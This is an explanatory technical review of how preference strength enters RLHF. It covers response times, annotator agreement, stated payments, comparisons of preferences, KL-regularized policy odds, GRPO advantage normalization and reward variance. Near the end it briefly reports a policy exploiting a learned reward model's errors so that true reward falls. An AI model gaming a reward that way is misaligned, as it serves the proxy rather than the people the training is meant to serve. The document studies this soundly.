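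In the simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues gave each item 20 random attributes and a utility computed by a random neural network. Each run had 50 training comparisons in five groups, with response times scaled by a different factor in each group. One version had no noise. Another drew choices from a Bradley–Terry model and times from a separate formula, and a third used the drift-diffusion model for both. In the two noisy versions, about 8% of choices were wrong. The table shows averages over 100 runs, with accuracy in brackets.

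| Simulation | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 (77.7%) | 0.67 (82.1%) | 0.27 (69.0%) |
| Bradley–Terry choices | 0.53 (76.9%) | 0.68 (80.8%) | 0.26 (67.3%) |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 (76.3%) | 0.56 (77.7%) | 0.23 (67.2%) |

ResponseRank needed only 61–83% of the data to match Bradley–Terry, or roughly 9 to 20 fewer comparisons out of 50. The advantage was smallest in the drift-diffusion version, which is probably the most realistic. Grouping was essential, because when the researchers ranked comparisons from all the groups together, the distance correlation fell to between 0.33 and 0.42, below Bradley–Terry's. These results show that the method can use a good signal, but the simulations guarantee that response times carry one.

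A small experiment with simulated control tasks also trained policies. The strength signal was the true difference in reward, so it was as good as possible. Over five runs per task, the average final reward for merging onto a highway was 12.1 with ResponseRank and 11.6 with Bradley–Terry. For a swimming robot, it was 168 with ResponseRank and 21 with Bradley–Terry, but the confidence interval for the 168 extended about 200 in each direction. A walking robot did slightly worse with ResponseRank. Kaufmann and colleagues say that many of the differences fall within the confidence intervals.

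### Agreement and response time on MultiPref

For MultiPref, the researchers trained reward models from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using one annotation per pair, drawn at random. They repeated each experiment 30 times with different splits of the data. The agreement signal used all four annotations of a pair, with a slight preference counting half as much as a clear one. If three annotators clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, agreement is (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625. The table shows scores on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2.

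| Training | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| ResponseRank, agreement | 80.0 | 55.6 |
| ResponseRank, stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| ResponseRank, response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| ResponseRank, random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |

Inferring strength from agreement added 3.0 points on RewardBench 2 and reached the final Bradley–Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength (each annotator's own label of "slight" or "clear") added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). A third of the comparisons had no partner with a different label to rank against, so the method treated them as ordinary Bradley–Terry comparisons.

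Response times did no better than a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the recorded time covers not only the choice but also rating its strength, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and giving reasons. The data fit this explanation. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with agreement. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the second correlation to −0.05, so length accounted for part of it. A dataset that times a simple choice between two answers might give a better result, but the time would still include reading the answers.

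### Better accuracy is not evidence of strength

The reward model could have gained the 3.0 points without learning how much people care, because agreement also indicates which labels are reliable. If all four annotators prefer A, a randomly drawn label almost certainly matches the majority, but if they split two against two, the label is random. Ranking the divided pair lower discourages the model from learning a large gap from a random label. This could improve accuracy even if agreement were unrelated to strength. Annotators can also agree unanimously when the preference is weak, such as when the responses differ only by a typo.

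The Bradley–Terry model was also trained on only one annotation per pair, while the agreement signal used four. Kaufmann and colleagues partly addressed this difference by giving the Bradley–Terry model the agreement scores as soft labels. This added only 0.5 points on RewardBench 2 (p = 0.314), so the ranking loss seems to make better use of the extra annotations. It could be using them to discount unreliable labels, to learn preference strength, or both.

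Results on MultiPref's own test set give another reason for caution. Ranking comparisons in a random order raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.2%, although a random order contains no information about strength. The researchers attribute this to regularisation, meaning that the ranking loss keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training reached 74.2% when it stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. On RewardBench 2, the random order lowered the score by about five points, so the gain from agreement there did depend on an informative signal, but information about which labels to trust would be enough to produce that gain, even without information about preference strength.

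The distance correlation can't show whether a method measures the strength of preferences between real answers, because nobody knows those answers' true utilities. As a substitute, Kaufmann and colleagues propose training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and treating its scores as the truth when testing models trained on smaller parts of it. This would show whether a method reaches the same score gaps with less data, but not whether those gaps measure strength. A model that gave a typo and dangerous medical advice equally large gaps would still score well if the full Bradley–Terry model did the same.

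## Asking for strength through money or comparisons of comparisons

Developers can also ask annotators how much an improvement matters in ways that give more information than a word like "much". One way is to ask what they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If someone would pay 5 cents to correct a typo and $50 to correct a dose, the second correction matters a thousand times as much to them, as long as money is a fair measure. Another way is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. The replies contain no numbers, but enough of them determine a cardinal scale.

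### The theorem of Suppes and Winet

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, prove this for a person who makes two kinds of judgement. Given two options, the person can say which is better. Given four options x, y, z and w, the person can also say whether x and y differ more than z and w do. The theorem has eleven axioms, which include the following:

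- Both kinds of judgement are complete and transitive.
- Any two options have a midpoint, which is an option that differs equally from both.
- Differences add up. If two neighbouring steps are each no larger than their counterparts elsewhere on the scale, the combined step is no larger either.
- No difference is infinitely larger than another, so finitely many small steps always cover a large one.

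If the axioms hold, there is a utility function φ that puts the options in the right order and for which

|φ(x) − φ(y)| ≤ |φ(z) − φ(w)| exactly when x and y differ no more than z and w

Any other function with these properties equals aφ + b for some positive a, so only the unit and the origin are arbitrary.

Midpoints define the scale, as in Debreu's theorem, but annotators identify them directly instead of through choice frequencies. The worst answer to a prompt has the value 0, the best has 1, and the answer halfway between them has ½. To place a new answer, an annotator says whether it differs more from the worst answer or from the best, which puts it above or below ½. Asking the same question about the ends of the remaining interval narrows the value to a quarter of the scale, and ten questions narrow it to within a thousandth.

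Annotators can judge which of two preferences is stronger even if they would make the same choices every time. For example, an annotator who always rejects responses with dangerous medical advice or a typo can still say that the dangerous advice matters more. Annotators can also compare preferences about different prompts, which puts the strengths of those preferences in a common unit.

Economists doubted that such judgements had anything to do with behaviour. Baccelli and Mongin quote Roy Allen, who objected in 1935 that acts of choice can't express them and that only introspection or questioning could support them. Suppes and Winet reply with the example of a housewife who receives a toaster and a waxer. She can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, she would rather own a waffle iron and a waxer than a toaster and a blender. This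 ordinary choice between two bundles shows which trade she gains more from, provided the appliances neither complement nor replace each other.

For chatbots, the equivalent is a choice between a model that gives the better answer only to the first prompt and one that gives the better answer only to the second. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem leaves out this kind of choice. Independence seems a safer assumption here than in a kitchen, since an answer about tax rarely makes an answer about poetry more useful.

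Suppes and Winet also describe a version with money. Someone who owns two inferior items considers paying to upgrade each, and the larger payment shows the larger difference in utility. The payments have to rise with the differences, but not in proportion to them. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Luce and Suppes still knew of no experiments in 1965 that had measured utility differences in these ways.

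### Prices for 25,000 pairs of answers

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 payment judgements on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. Annotators placed the better answer on top and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Some labels in their dataset use a different unit, in which a reference improvement is worth 1.

The five annotators were undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience. They earned about $15 an hour and said that naming a price made each item take roughly 6–10% longer, though nobody timed this carefully. Each training pair got a price from one annotator. On a small separate set, Whitfill and Slocum found about 67% congruence between annotators, which doesn't measure how closely the amounts matched.

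In one example, an annotator entered a price of 6.34 for a list of common data structures when the alternative was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another, the price was 0.13 for an explanation of the term "nuclear family" that was slightly more formal and informative than the alternative.

To train on a payment w, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error:

(r(preferred) − r(other) − w)²

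With enough data, the reward gap converges to the average payment. If the ten people who compared answers A and B each paid what their preference was worth, the gap would be 1.4 in B's favour, the true average difference. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a policy trained on such rewards would be the best available if payments covered every pair of answers and measured value exactly. Their experiments use cardinal DPO (CDPO), which applies the same squared error to the policy's own implicit rewards.

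On held-out payments, CDPO's squared error was 55.92% lower than that of ordinary DPO, which learns from the binary choices. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the errors would have been similar if the payments had added only noise. But CDPO trains on the quantity the test measures, which alone can lower the error. Suppose three improvements are worth 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 2, 4 and 6 gets their relative sizes right but has an average squared error of 4.67. A model that predicts 2 every time doesn't distinguish between the improvements, but its error is 0.67, which is 86% lower.

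Whitfill and Slocum reduce this problem by scaling the payments to have the same standard deviation as Bradley–Terry gaps. Even then, gaps unrelated to the payments have twice the squared error of always predicting the average payment. A method could therefore reduce the error by 50% just by predicting values close to the average, so the 55.92% reduction is weak evidence that CDPO learned preference strength. A fairer test would first rescale DPO's gaps to fit the payments as well as possible, or compare how strongly each method's gaps correlate with the payments.

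### Training policies on prices

Whitfill and Slocum ran a better test, in which annotators compared whole models. The models in each pair differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge the overall trade-off. Annotators chose between the answers to each prompt, put a price on each difference and then said which model they preferred. CDPO put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

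The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO was right in 91.7% of these and DPO in 33.3%, where a tie counts as a success for both. These percentages imply 12 ties, 32 cases in which only CDPO was right and 4 in which only DPO was right. This is good evidence that payments help predict how the same person trades one prompt against another. But an annotator who has just written down three prices may add them up when choosing a model, which would make the agreement less impressive. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several designs and expanded this one because it looked promising.

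Next, they simulated the preferences with a reward model and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. CDPO received the exact reward differences, while DPO received only their signs. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This shows how much strength can help when the labels are perfect and the reward model that produced them also scores the result, but real prices are much noisier.

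The last experiment used the human payments. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favoured the answer that people preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
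| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results fit the theory, since CDPO was right about as often as DPO overall but did better where more was at stake and worse on style. However, the differences are small and have no reported margins of error. The style figures equal six-ninths and five-ninths, so they may come from very few pairs. On Arena Hard, CDPO won 55% more often than DPO, but both models lost to GPT-4 at least 94% of the time. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed.

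The results also depended heavily on β, the weight of the KL penalty, which was 0.1 in the table. With β at 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred answer 65.0% of the time and DPO 50.0%. With β at 0.25, both did so only 34.0% of the time, far worse than guessing. CDPO scored higher than DPO on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings, but swings this large make a difference of three or four points unreliable.

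### Using one preference as another's margin

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, train on judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. They hope that people will find this question easier to answer consistently than a request for a number. If g(strong) is the reward gap for the stronger preference and g(weak) the gap for the weaker one, the loss is

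−log σ( g(strong) − g(weak) )

This is Llama 2's margin loss, except that the margin is the model's current gap for the weaker preference rather than a number developers choose for each grade. Training treats this margin as a constant, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The loss always pushes up the gap for the stronger preference, and that gap then serves as a larger margin for other preferences. In early versions, the loss could explode. Chittepu and colleagues therefore limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

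Chittepu and colleagues derived the labels for their main experiments from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which AI judges score answers. In each pair of preferences, the one with the larger score difference counted as stronger. About 60,000 preferences could form 1.8 billion pairs, but the team used only 120,000 of those pairs. In one version, they paired preferences at random. Training reinforces only the stronger preference in each pair, so the strongest preferences got the most training and the weakest got none. In a second, balanced version, they matched each preference with two weaker ones so that all had roughly equal influence.

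The table compares these versions with three forms of DPO on a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy and correlation are measured against the UltraFeedback scores. The win rate is against plain DPO, as judged by the reward model UltraRM, and the last column is a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation of gaps with score differences | Win rate | AlpacaEval |
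|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – | 11.7% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss scaled by scores | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Balanced pairs of preferences | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Random pairs of preferences | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The balanced version improved accuracy by almost nine points but made the gap sizes less faithful. It got more of the weak preferences right and fewer of the strong ones. Random pairing left accuracy unchanged, yet its gaps matched the score differences best and it produced the best policy. This supports the idea that a policy can benefit from preference strength even if the number of correct choices stays the same. However, the lead over margins taken directly from the scores was small, and UltraRM had itself been trained on UltraFeedback.

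Chittepu and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1-mini which preference was stronger in random pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. Training on its answers gave an accuracy of 63.0%, compared with 62.8% for plain DPO, and scores on RewardBench were about equal. The resulting policy beat plain DPO 62.2% of the time, while a policy trained with margins from the UltraFeedback scores did so 56.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval, the two policies scored 11.1% and 10.4%, a difference within the uncertainty.

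Part of the gain may come from longer training, because two pairs per preference means twice as many training examples. On the full dataset, the other methods still did worse after a second pass. But in a test with 7,500 preferences, the new method won only 57% of the time when it had as many training examples as the others, while margins from the scores won 60%. The new method won 71% with twice as many examples and 77% with four times as many. Chittepu and colleagues present this as a strength of their method in small datasets, but they didn't give the other methods the same extra training in that test.

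Their tests with noisy labels raise another doubt. They flipped labels more often when two preferences were close in strength. At the highest noise level, if one difference in scores exceeded the other by 3 points, the label was right only 55% of the time. The win rate for random pairs was still 59%, compared with 56% at the lowest noise level and 62.4% without noise. Chittepu and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, but nearly random labels contain very little information about strength, so much of the improvement probably has another cause.

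No people answered the new question in any of these experiments. Chittepu and colleagues point to MACBETH, a 1994 method that helps decision-makers build cardinal scales from comparisons of differences. But comparing preferences between chatbot answers can require reading two prompts and four answers for each judgement. In a user study in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), participants found ordinary comparisons slightly but consistently easier than indicating strength on a slider, although the slider gave better results overall. The study didn't test comparisons between preferences, which could be harder than either.

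### Hypothetical payments and the value of money

Whitfill and Slocum's annotators never had to pay the prices they named. In an ideal experiment, some participants would hand over the money and receive the better answer, but Whitfill and Slocum consider this difficult to arrange for language models. They cite a 2005 meta-analysis by James Murphy and colleagues as evidence that real and hypothetical payments are not very different. Across its 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, though some ratios were much higher. A 2020 meta-analysis by Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found that people overstated what they would pay for consumer goods by 21% on average, and by more for expensive products.

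If everyone overstated every price by 35%, the reward model would learn the same relative gaps. The bias matters only when it varies. For example, if people overstate a price of $1 by 10% and a price of $10 by 50%, the stated prices are $1.10 and $15, a ratio of 13.6 instead of 10. That error is tolerable because binary choices, even perfectly consistent ones, would not determine the ratio at all. But participants in those studies were mostly pricing things they might want themselves. An annotator has to imagine being the person who asked about data structures, and such guesses could be much less accurate.

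Whitfill and Slocum also assume that value is linear in money, so that $5 is worth exactly five times as much as $1. This is reasonable for small sums but fails for lethal advice. People can't pay more than they have, and some would refuse to name any price, so payments understate differences in value where errors are most serious. Suppes and Winet's version doesn't assume linearity because it uses only the order of the payments, and a ranking loss such as ResponseRank's could do the same. But Suppes and Winet's version still requires that every difference between options can be exactly offset by some sum of money, which Baccelli and Mongin consider a significant assumption when options vary in several ways.

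Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, which removes overall differences between people. This can also remove differences between prompts, because the annotators priced different pairs. If one annotator got most of the medical questions, that person's prices would vary more, and the division would make medical errors look less important. Randomly assigning thousands of pairs to each annotator would largely prevent this.

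### Exaggeration

When preference strength counts, annotators can influence the model more by reporting a larger number. If one of A's six supporters wrote 16 instead of 1, A would win 21 to 20. In a binary comparison, that person could only vote for A.

Dividing by the standard deviation stops people from gaining influence by inflating all their prices, but they can still gain it by inflating a few. Suppose an annotator prices one of 5,000 pairs at a large sum and the rest at almost nothing. After the division, the large price becomes about 71, while an ordinary annotator's prices are mostly around 1 or 2. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators had little reason to do this, since they earned an hourly wage and bonuses for congruence. Users who want a chatbot to favour their politics or products would have a reason.

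Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying payments from a fixed budget, which would force people to give up influence on one prompt to gain it on another. But a strategic annotator might spend everything on their favourite prompt. Charging the square of the influence, as in quadratic voting, discourages this. If an improvement is worth v to someone and x units of influence cost x², the best choice is x = v/2, so influence is proportional to how much the person cares. This assumes that each unit of influence is equally useful and that everyone values the budget equally.

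Another defence against exaggeration is to fit the median payment instead of the average, because a single extreme price hardly moves the median. But the median can also lose the information about preference strength that the payments were supposed to supply. For the ten people, the median is 1 in A's favour, just as it would be if B's supporters cared no more than A's.

Comparisons between preferences limit exaggeration in a different way. An annotator can say one preference is stronger than another but can't say it is seventy times as strong, and each judgement has a limited effect on the loss. An annotator could still exaggerate by always rating preferences about a favourite topic as stronger than others. Those answers might be consistent, in which case checking for contradictions wouldn't reveal the exaggeration.

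## How policy training uses the size of a reward gap

Grades, response times and payments affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. Under the standard training objective, the odds that the policy writes the higher-scoring of two answers grow exponentially with the gap between their scores. But some popular training methods discard most of the information about the size of the gap.

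### The policy's odds between two answers

For a single prompt, the standard objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sums run over all possible answers y. The task is to find the probabilities π(y) that make this as large as possible while still adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

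r(y) − β · ( ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

and therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the same for every answer and makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we divide one answer's probability by another's:

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The trained policy's odds are the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β).

Suppose the starting model writes only two answers, equally often, and β is 0.5. With a reward gap of 1, the odds become e² = 7.4 to 1, so the trained policy writes the better answer 88% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then 0.33 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). With a gap of 3, the odds are 403 to 1, the better answer appears 99.75% of the time, and the divergence is 0.68 nats. If the policy always wrote the better answer, the divergence would be 0.69 nats.

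When the starting model favours the worse answer, training reverses that preference only if the reward gap is large enough to overcome the starting odds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the better answer scores 1.0 and the worse one 0.75, but the starting model is 6.7 times as likely to write the worse one. After training, the two are equally likely if β is 0.13. The trained policy favours the worse answer at a β of 0.15 and the better one at 0.10. If two answers have the same score, training leaves their relative odds unchanged.

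The exponential formula depends on the direction of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some methods, perhaps unintentionally, penalise the divergence of the starting model from the policy instead. In the two-answer example, the policy would then give the better answer 81% of the time for a gap of 1 and 92% for a gap of 3, so large gaps would matter less.

### Sharing a limited KL budget

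If β is fixed and the policy can treat every prompt separately, the best policy on one prompt doesn't depend on the reward gaps on any other. When the total divergence across prompts is limited, diverging more on one prompt leaves less divergence for the others. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a KL penalty is mathematically equivalent to such a limit when β is set so that the policy's total divergence exactly reaches the limit.

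The table compares two equally common prompts with even starting odds, one with a reward gap of 1 and the other with a gap of 3. It shows how often the policy writes the better answer to each, and how much of the total KL goes to the prompt with the larger gap.

| β | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Larger gap's share of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 65% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99.75% | 67% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 50% |

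When the KL budget is small, each prompt's share is roughly proportional to the square of its reward gap, so a prompt whose gap is three times another's gets about nine times as much KL. If the budget is large, the policy can give the better answer to both prompts nearly every time, and the sizes of the gaps hardly matter.

Suppose the reward model learns equal gaps for these two prompts, and the policy has the same total budget as in the middle row. The policy would then write the better answer to each prompt 95% of the time. That is up from 88% for the prompt with less at stake, but on the other prompt the worse answer now appears once in 21 attempts instead of once in 400. If that answer recommends a dangerous dose, the change does more harm than good. Yet the policy's total improvement over the starting model, measured by the original gaps, falls by only 3%, or by 10% with the tight budget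 in the top row. The loss grows when important prompts are rare. If only one prompt in a hundred had an important difference between its answers, spreading a tight budget evenly would achieve about a tenth of the possible improvement.

GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as commonly used. They calculate that at this value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the worse one if the starting odds are even. A policy that reached these odds would write its highest-scoring answer to every prompt, and only the order of the scores would matter. But training usually stops long before that point, and all prompts share the same network weights, so gap sizes still influence which prompts improve first and which way the shared weights move.

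### Units and choice frequencies

The formula uses only the ratio of the gap to β, so multiplying every gap by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Therefore, only the relative sizes of the gaps are informative.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that when β is 1 and the policy starts out equally likely to give each answer, it learns to give each one as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. If 70% of annotators prefer an answer that recommends tea to one that recommends coffee, and the reward model has learned this correctly, the policy recommends tea 70% of the time. When β is 0.1, the 7 to 3 odds are raised to the tenth power, so the policy recommends tea 99.98% of the time. Without a KL penalty, even a 51% majority would make the policy recommend tea every time.

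Uneven starting odds also prevent the trained policy from matching the reward model's preferences. If the starting model recommends tea only 10% of the time, the trained policy does so 21% of the time at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even if the reward model is perfect. Uneven starting odds are probably the norm. When the researchers sampled pairs of answers from a Llama 2 model, the model was usually far more likely to write one than the other, possibly because longer answers have much lower probabilities.

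One proposal replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so the optimal policy no longer depends on the starting model. Used alone, this term made a small model produce nonsense, so a revised method uses the starting model to identify which answers are meaningful. On Llama 2, the revised method brought the policy's preferences about 29% closer to the reward model's.

Training a policy to match how often annotators chose each answer makes sense when they differ in taste, as with tea and coffee, but less sense when some of them made a mistake. If 1% of annotators overlooked a lethal dose, the policy would recommend that dose 1% of the time.

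### Which methods use the size of a gap

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so stretching or squeezing them without changing that order leads to the same pick. Rejection sampling, which trains the policy on winning answers, also uses only the order if developers choose winners separately for each prompt. If they choose the highest scores in the whole dataset, the result also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which comparisons can't determine.

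Policy gradient methods use gap sizes more directly. The policy writes an answer, and training raises or lowers the answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, which is its score minus a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method used to train InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average score of the policy's other answers to the same prompt. If the policy writes two answers to a prompt and they score 0 and 1, their RLOO advantages are −1 and 1. If they score 0 and 3, the advantages are −3 and 3, and the gradient is three times as large. PPO also limits how far a single update can change a probability, so very large advantages have a less than proportional effect.

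Many implementations rescale the scores or advantages. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a common method is to give them an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If developers do this across a batch of many prompts, they divide every gap by the same number, so a gap of 3 still has three times the influence of a gap of 1 elsewhere in the batch.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, rescales the scores within each prompt. The policy writes a group of answers to the prompt, and the advantage of answer i is

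Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with two answers per prompt, normalising the scores by their average and standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference. For scores of 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and 1. For scores of 0 and 3, the average and standard deviation are both 1.5, and the advantages are again −1 and 1.

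In the earlier example, with β at 0.5, let p be the policy's current probability of writing the better answer. The reward pushes the policy only when two sampled answers differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The average push on the log-odds is p(1 − p), and the KL penalty pulls back by β · p(1 − p) times the log-odds. These balance when the log-odds are 1/β = 2, so GRPO takes the policy to 88% on both prompts, whether the gap is 1 or 3. RLOO multiplies the push by the gap, so the policy reaches the original 88% for the gap of 1 and 99.75% for the gap of 3.

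With more than two answers, GRPO keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 give advantages of −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34, and so do scores of 0, 10 and 30. GRPO doesn't preserve how gaps compare between prompts, because each prompt has its own divisor. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the squared advantages add up to the same total for every prompt whose answers don't all have the same score. If seven of eight answers have equal scores and the other scores higher, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47 however small the difference, so correcting a typo would be reinforced as strongly as correcting a dose.

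DPO's way of scoring answers comes from the same closed-form policy. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, solve that formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · ln Z

The last term cancels in the reward gap between two answers to the same prompt. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss, so it fits the gaps and the policy at the same time.

| Method | Within a prompt | Between prompts |
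|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Order only | No comparison |
| PPO, RLOO | Size | Size |
| GRPO | Relative size, or only order with two answers | No comparison of size |
| DPO | Size inferred from choices | Size inferred from choices |

### The dispute over dividing by the spread

The variant Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Lambert shows that its advantages equal RLOO's apart from a constant factor, so they again reflect the size of the reward gaps. Another variant, DAPO, changes which groups contribute to training, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

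Published recipes differ on whether to divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. The September 2026 version of Lambert's book still includes the division in its definitions of GRPO and of GSPO, a newer method that changes a different part of the algorithm. But several recent papers that train on graded or learned rewards leave it out. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) subtracts the group average and multiplies by a fixed factor of 6. It explains that the division would give similar advantages to a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a group with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, even though the differences in quality are ten times larger in the first group. In a test, training without the division improved faster and reached higher rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses Dr. GRPO, which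 also omits the division, and *When Rewards Depend on the Group* uses unnormalised advantages throughout.

Noise is another reason to leave out the division. A reward model's scores contain errors, and when all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, those errors may account for most of the differences between scores. Dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry model, but made little difference when the rewards were noise-free.

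The case for dividing is strongest for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose one of eight attempts at a hard problem succeeds. The successful attempt's advantage is 2.47 with the division and 0.875 without it. If four attempts succeed, each has an advantage of 0.94 with the division and 0.5 without it. Dividing gives more weight to rare successes, which Lambert considers a potentially valuable signal. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt.

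Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also go wrong when developers combine several rewards. In *GDPO* (2026), a small language model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for the required format. The model used the correct format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO but never without the division. Normalising each reward separately before combining them gave the best results, with 81% correct format.

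None of these arguments for dividing depends on a correct answer to one maths problem mattering more than a correct answer to another. When stakes differ between prompts, dividing removes information that developers may have paid annotators to provide. If a developer collects payments or trains on graded labels and then uses standard GRPO, those payments or labels would have little effect on trade-offs between prompts.

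### Reward variance and the speed of learning

When training is short, the size of the gaps affects how far the policy gets. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through reward variance, which is the variance of the scores of the answers that the current policy writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two such answers. For two answers with a gap of g, where the policy writes the better one with probability p,

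reward variance = p · (1 − p) · g²

A reward gap of 3 between two answers gives a reward variance of 2.25 if the policy produces each answer half the time, but only 0.09 if it produces the better one 1% of the time. A large gap therefore has little effect on training if the policy almost never produces one of the two answers.

Razin and colleagues prove that policy gradient training needs at least a time proportional to v^(−1/3) to raise the average reward by a given amount, where v is the average reward variance at the start of training. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer, because the gradient shrinks with the variance and can't recover quickly during training.

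Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, depends only on the order of the scores. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. A reward model that gives one good answer a high score and every other answer the same low score fails to rank most pairs, but a policy trained with it can quickly learn to write the good answer. In best-of-n sampling, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

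To test this, the researchers treated the scores of ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward and trained five reward models on comparisons labelled with these scores. The five models differed in how many training prompts used answers from the starting policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, rather than from the UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model ranked answers in the same order as the true reward but had artificially smaller gaps between their scores. The researchers put all scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

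| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Each reward model was then used to train the policy with RLOO in three separate runs, each making six passes through the prompts. The perfectly accurate model with compressed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model did better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes began to fall, as the policy exploited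 their errors.

After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one strongly affects them. Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy isn't always negatively related to progress. Comparing the compressed and uncompressed versions of the true reward gives cleaner evidence, because the two versions rank all answers identically and differ only in their gaps.

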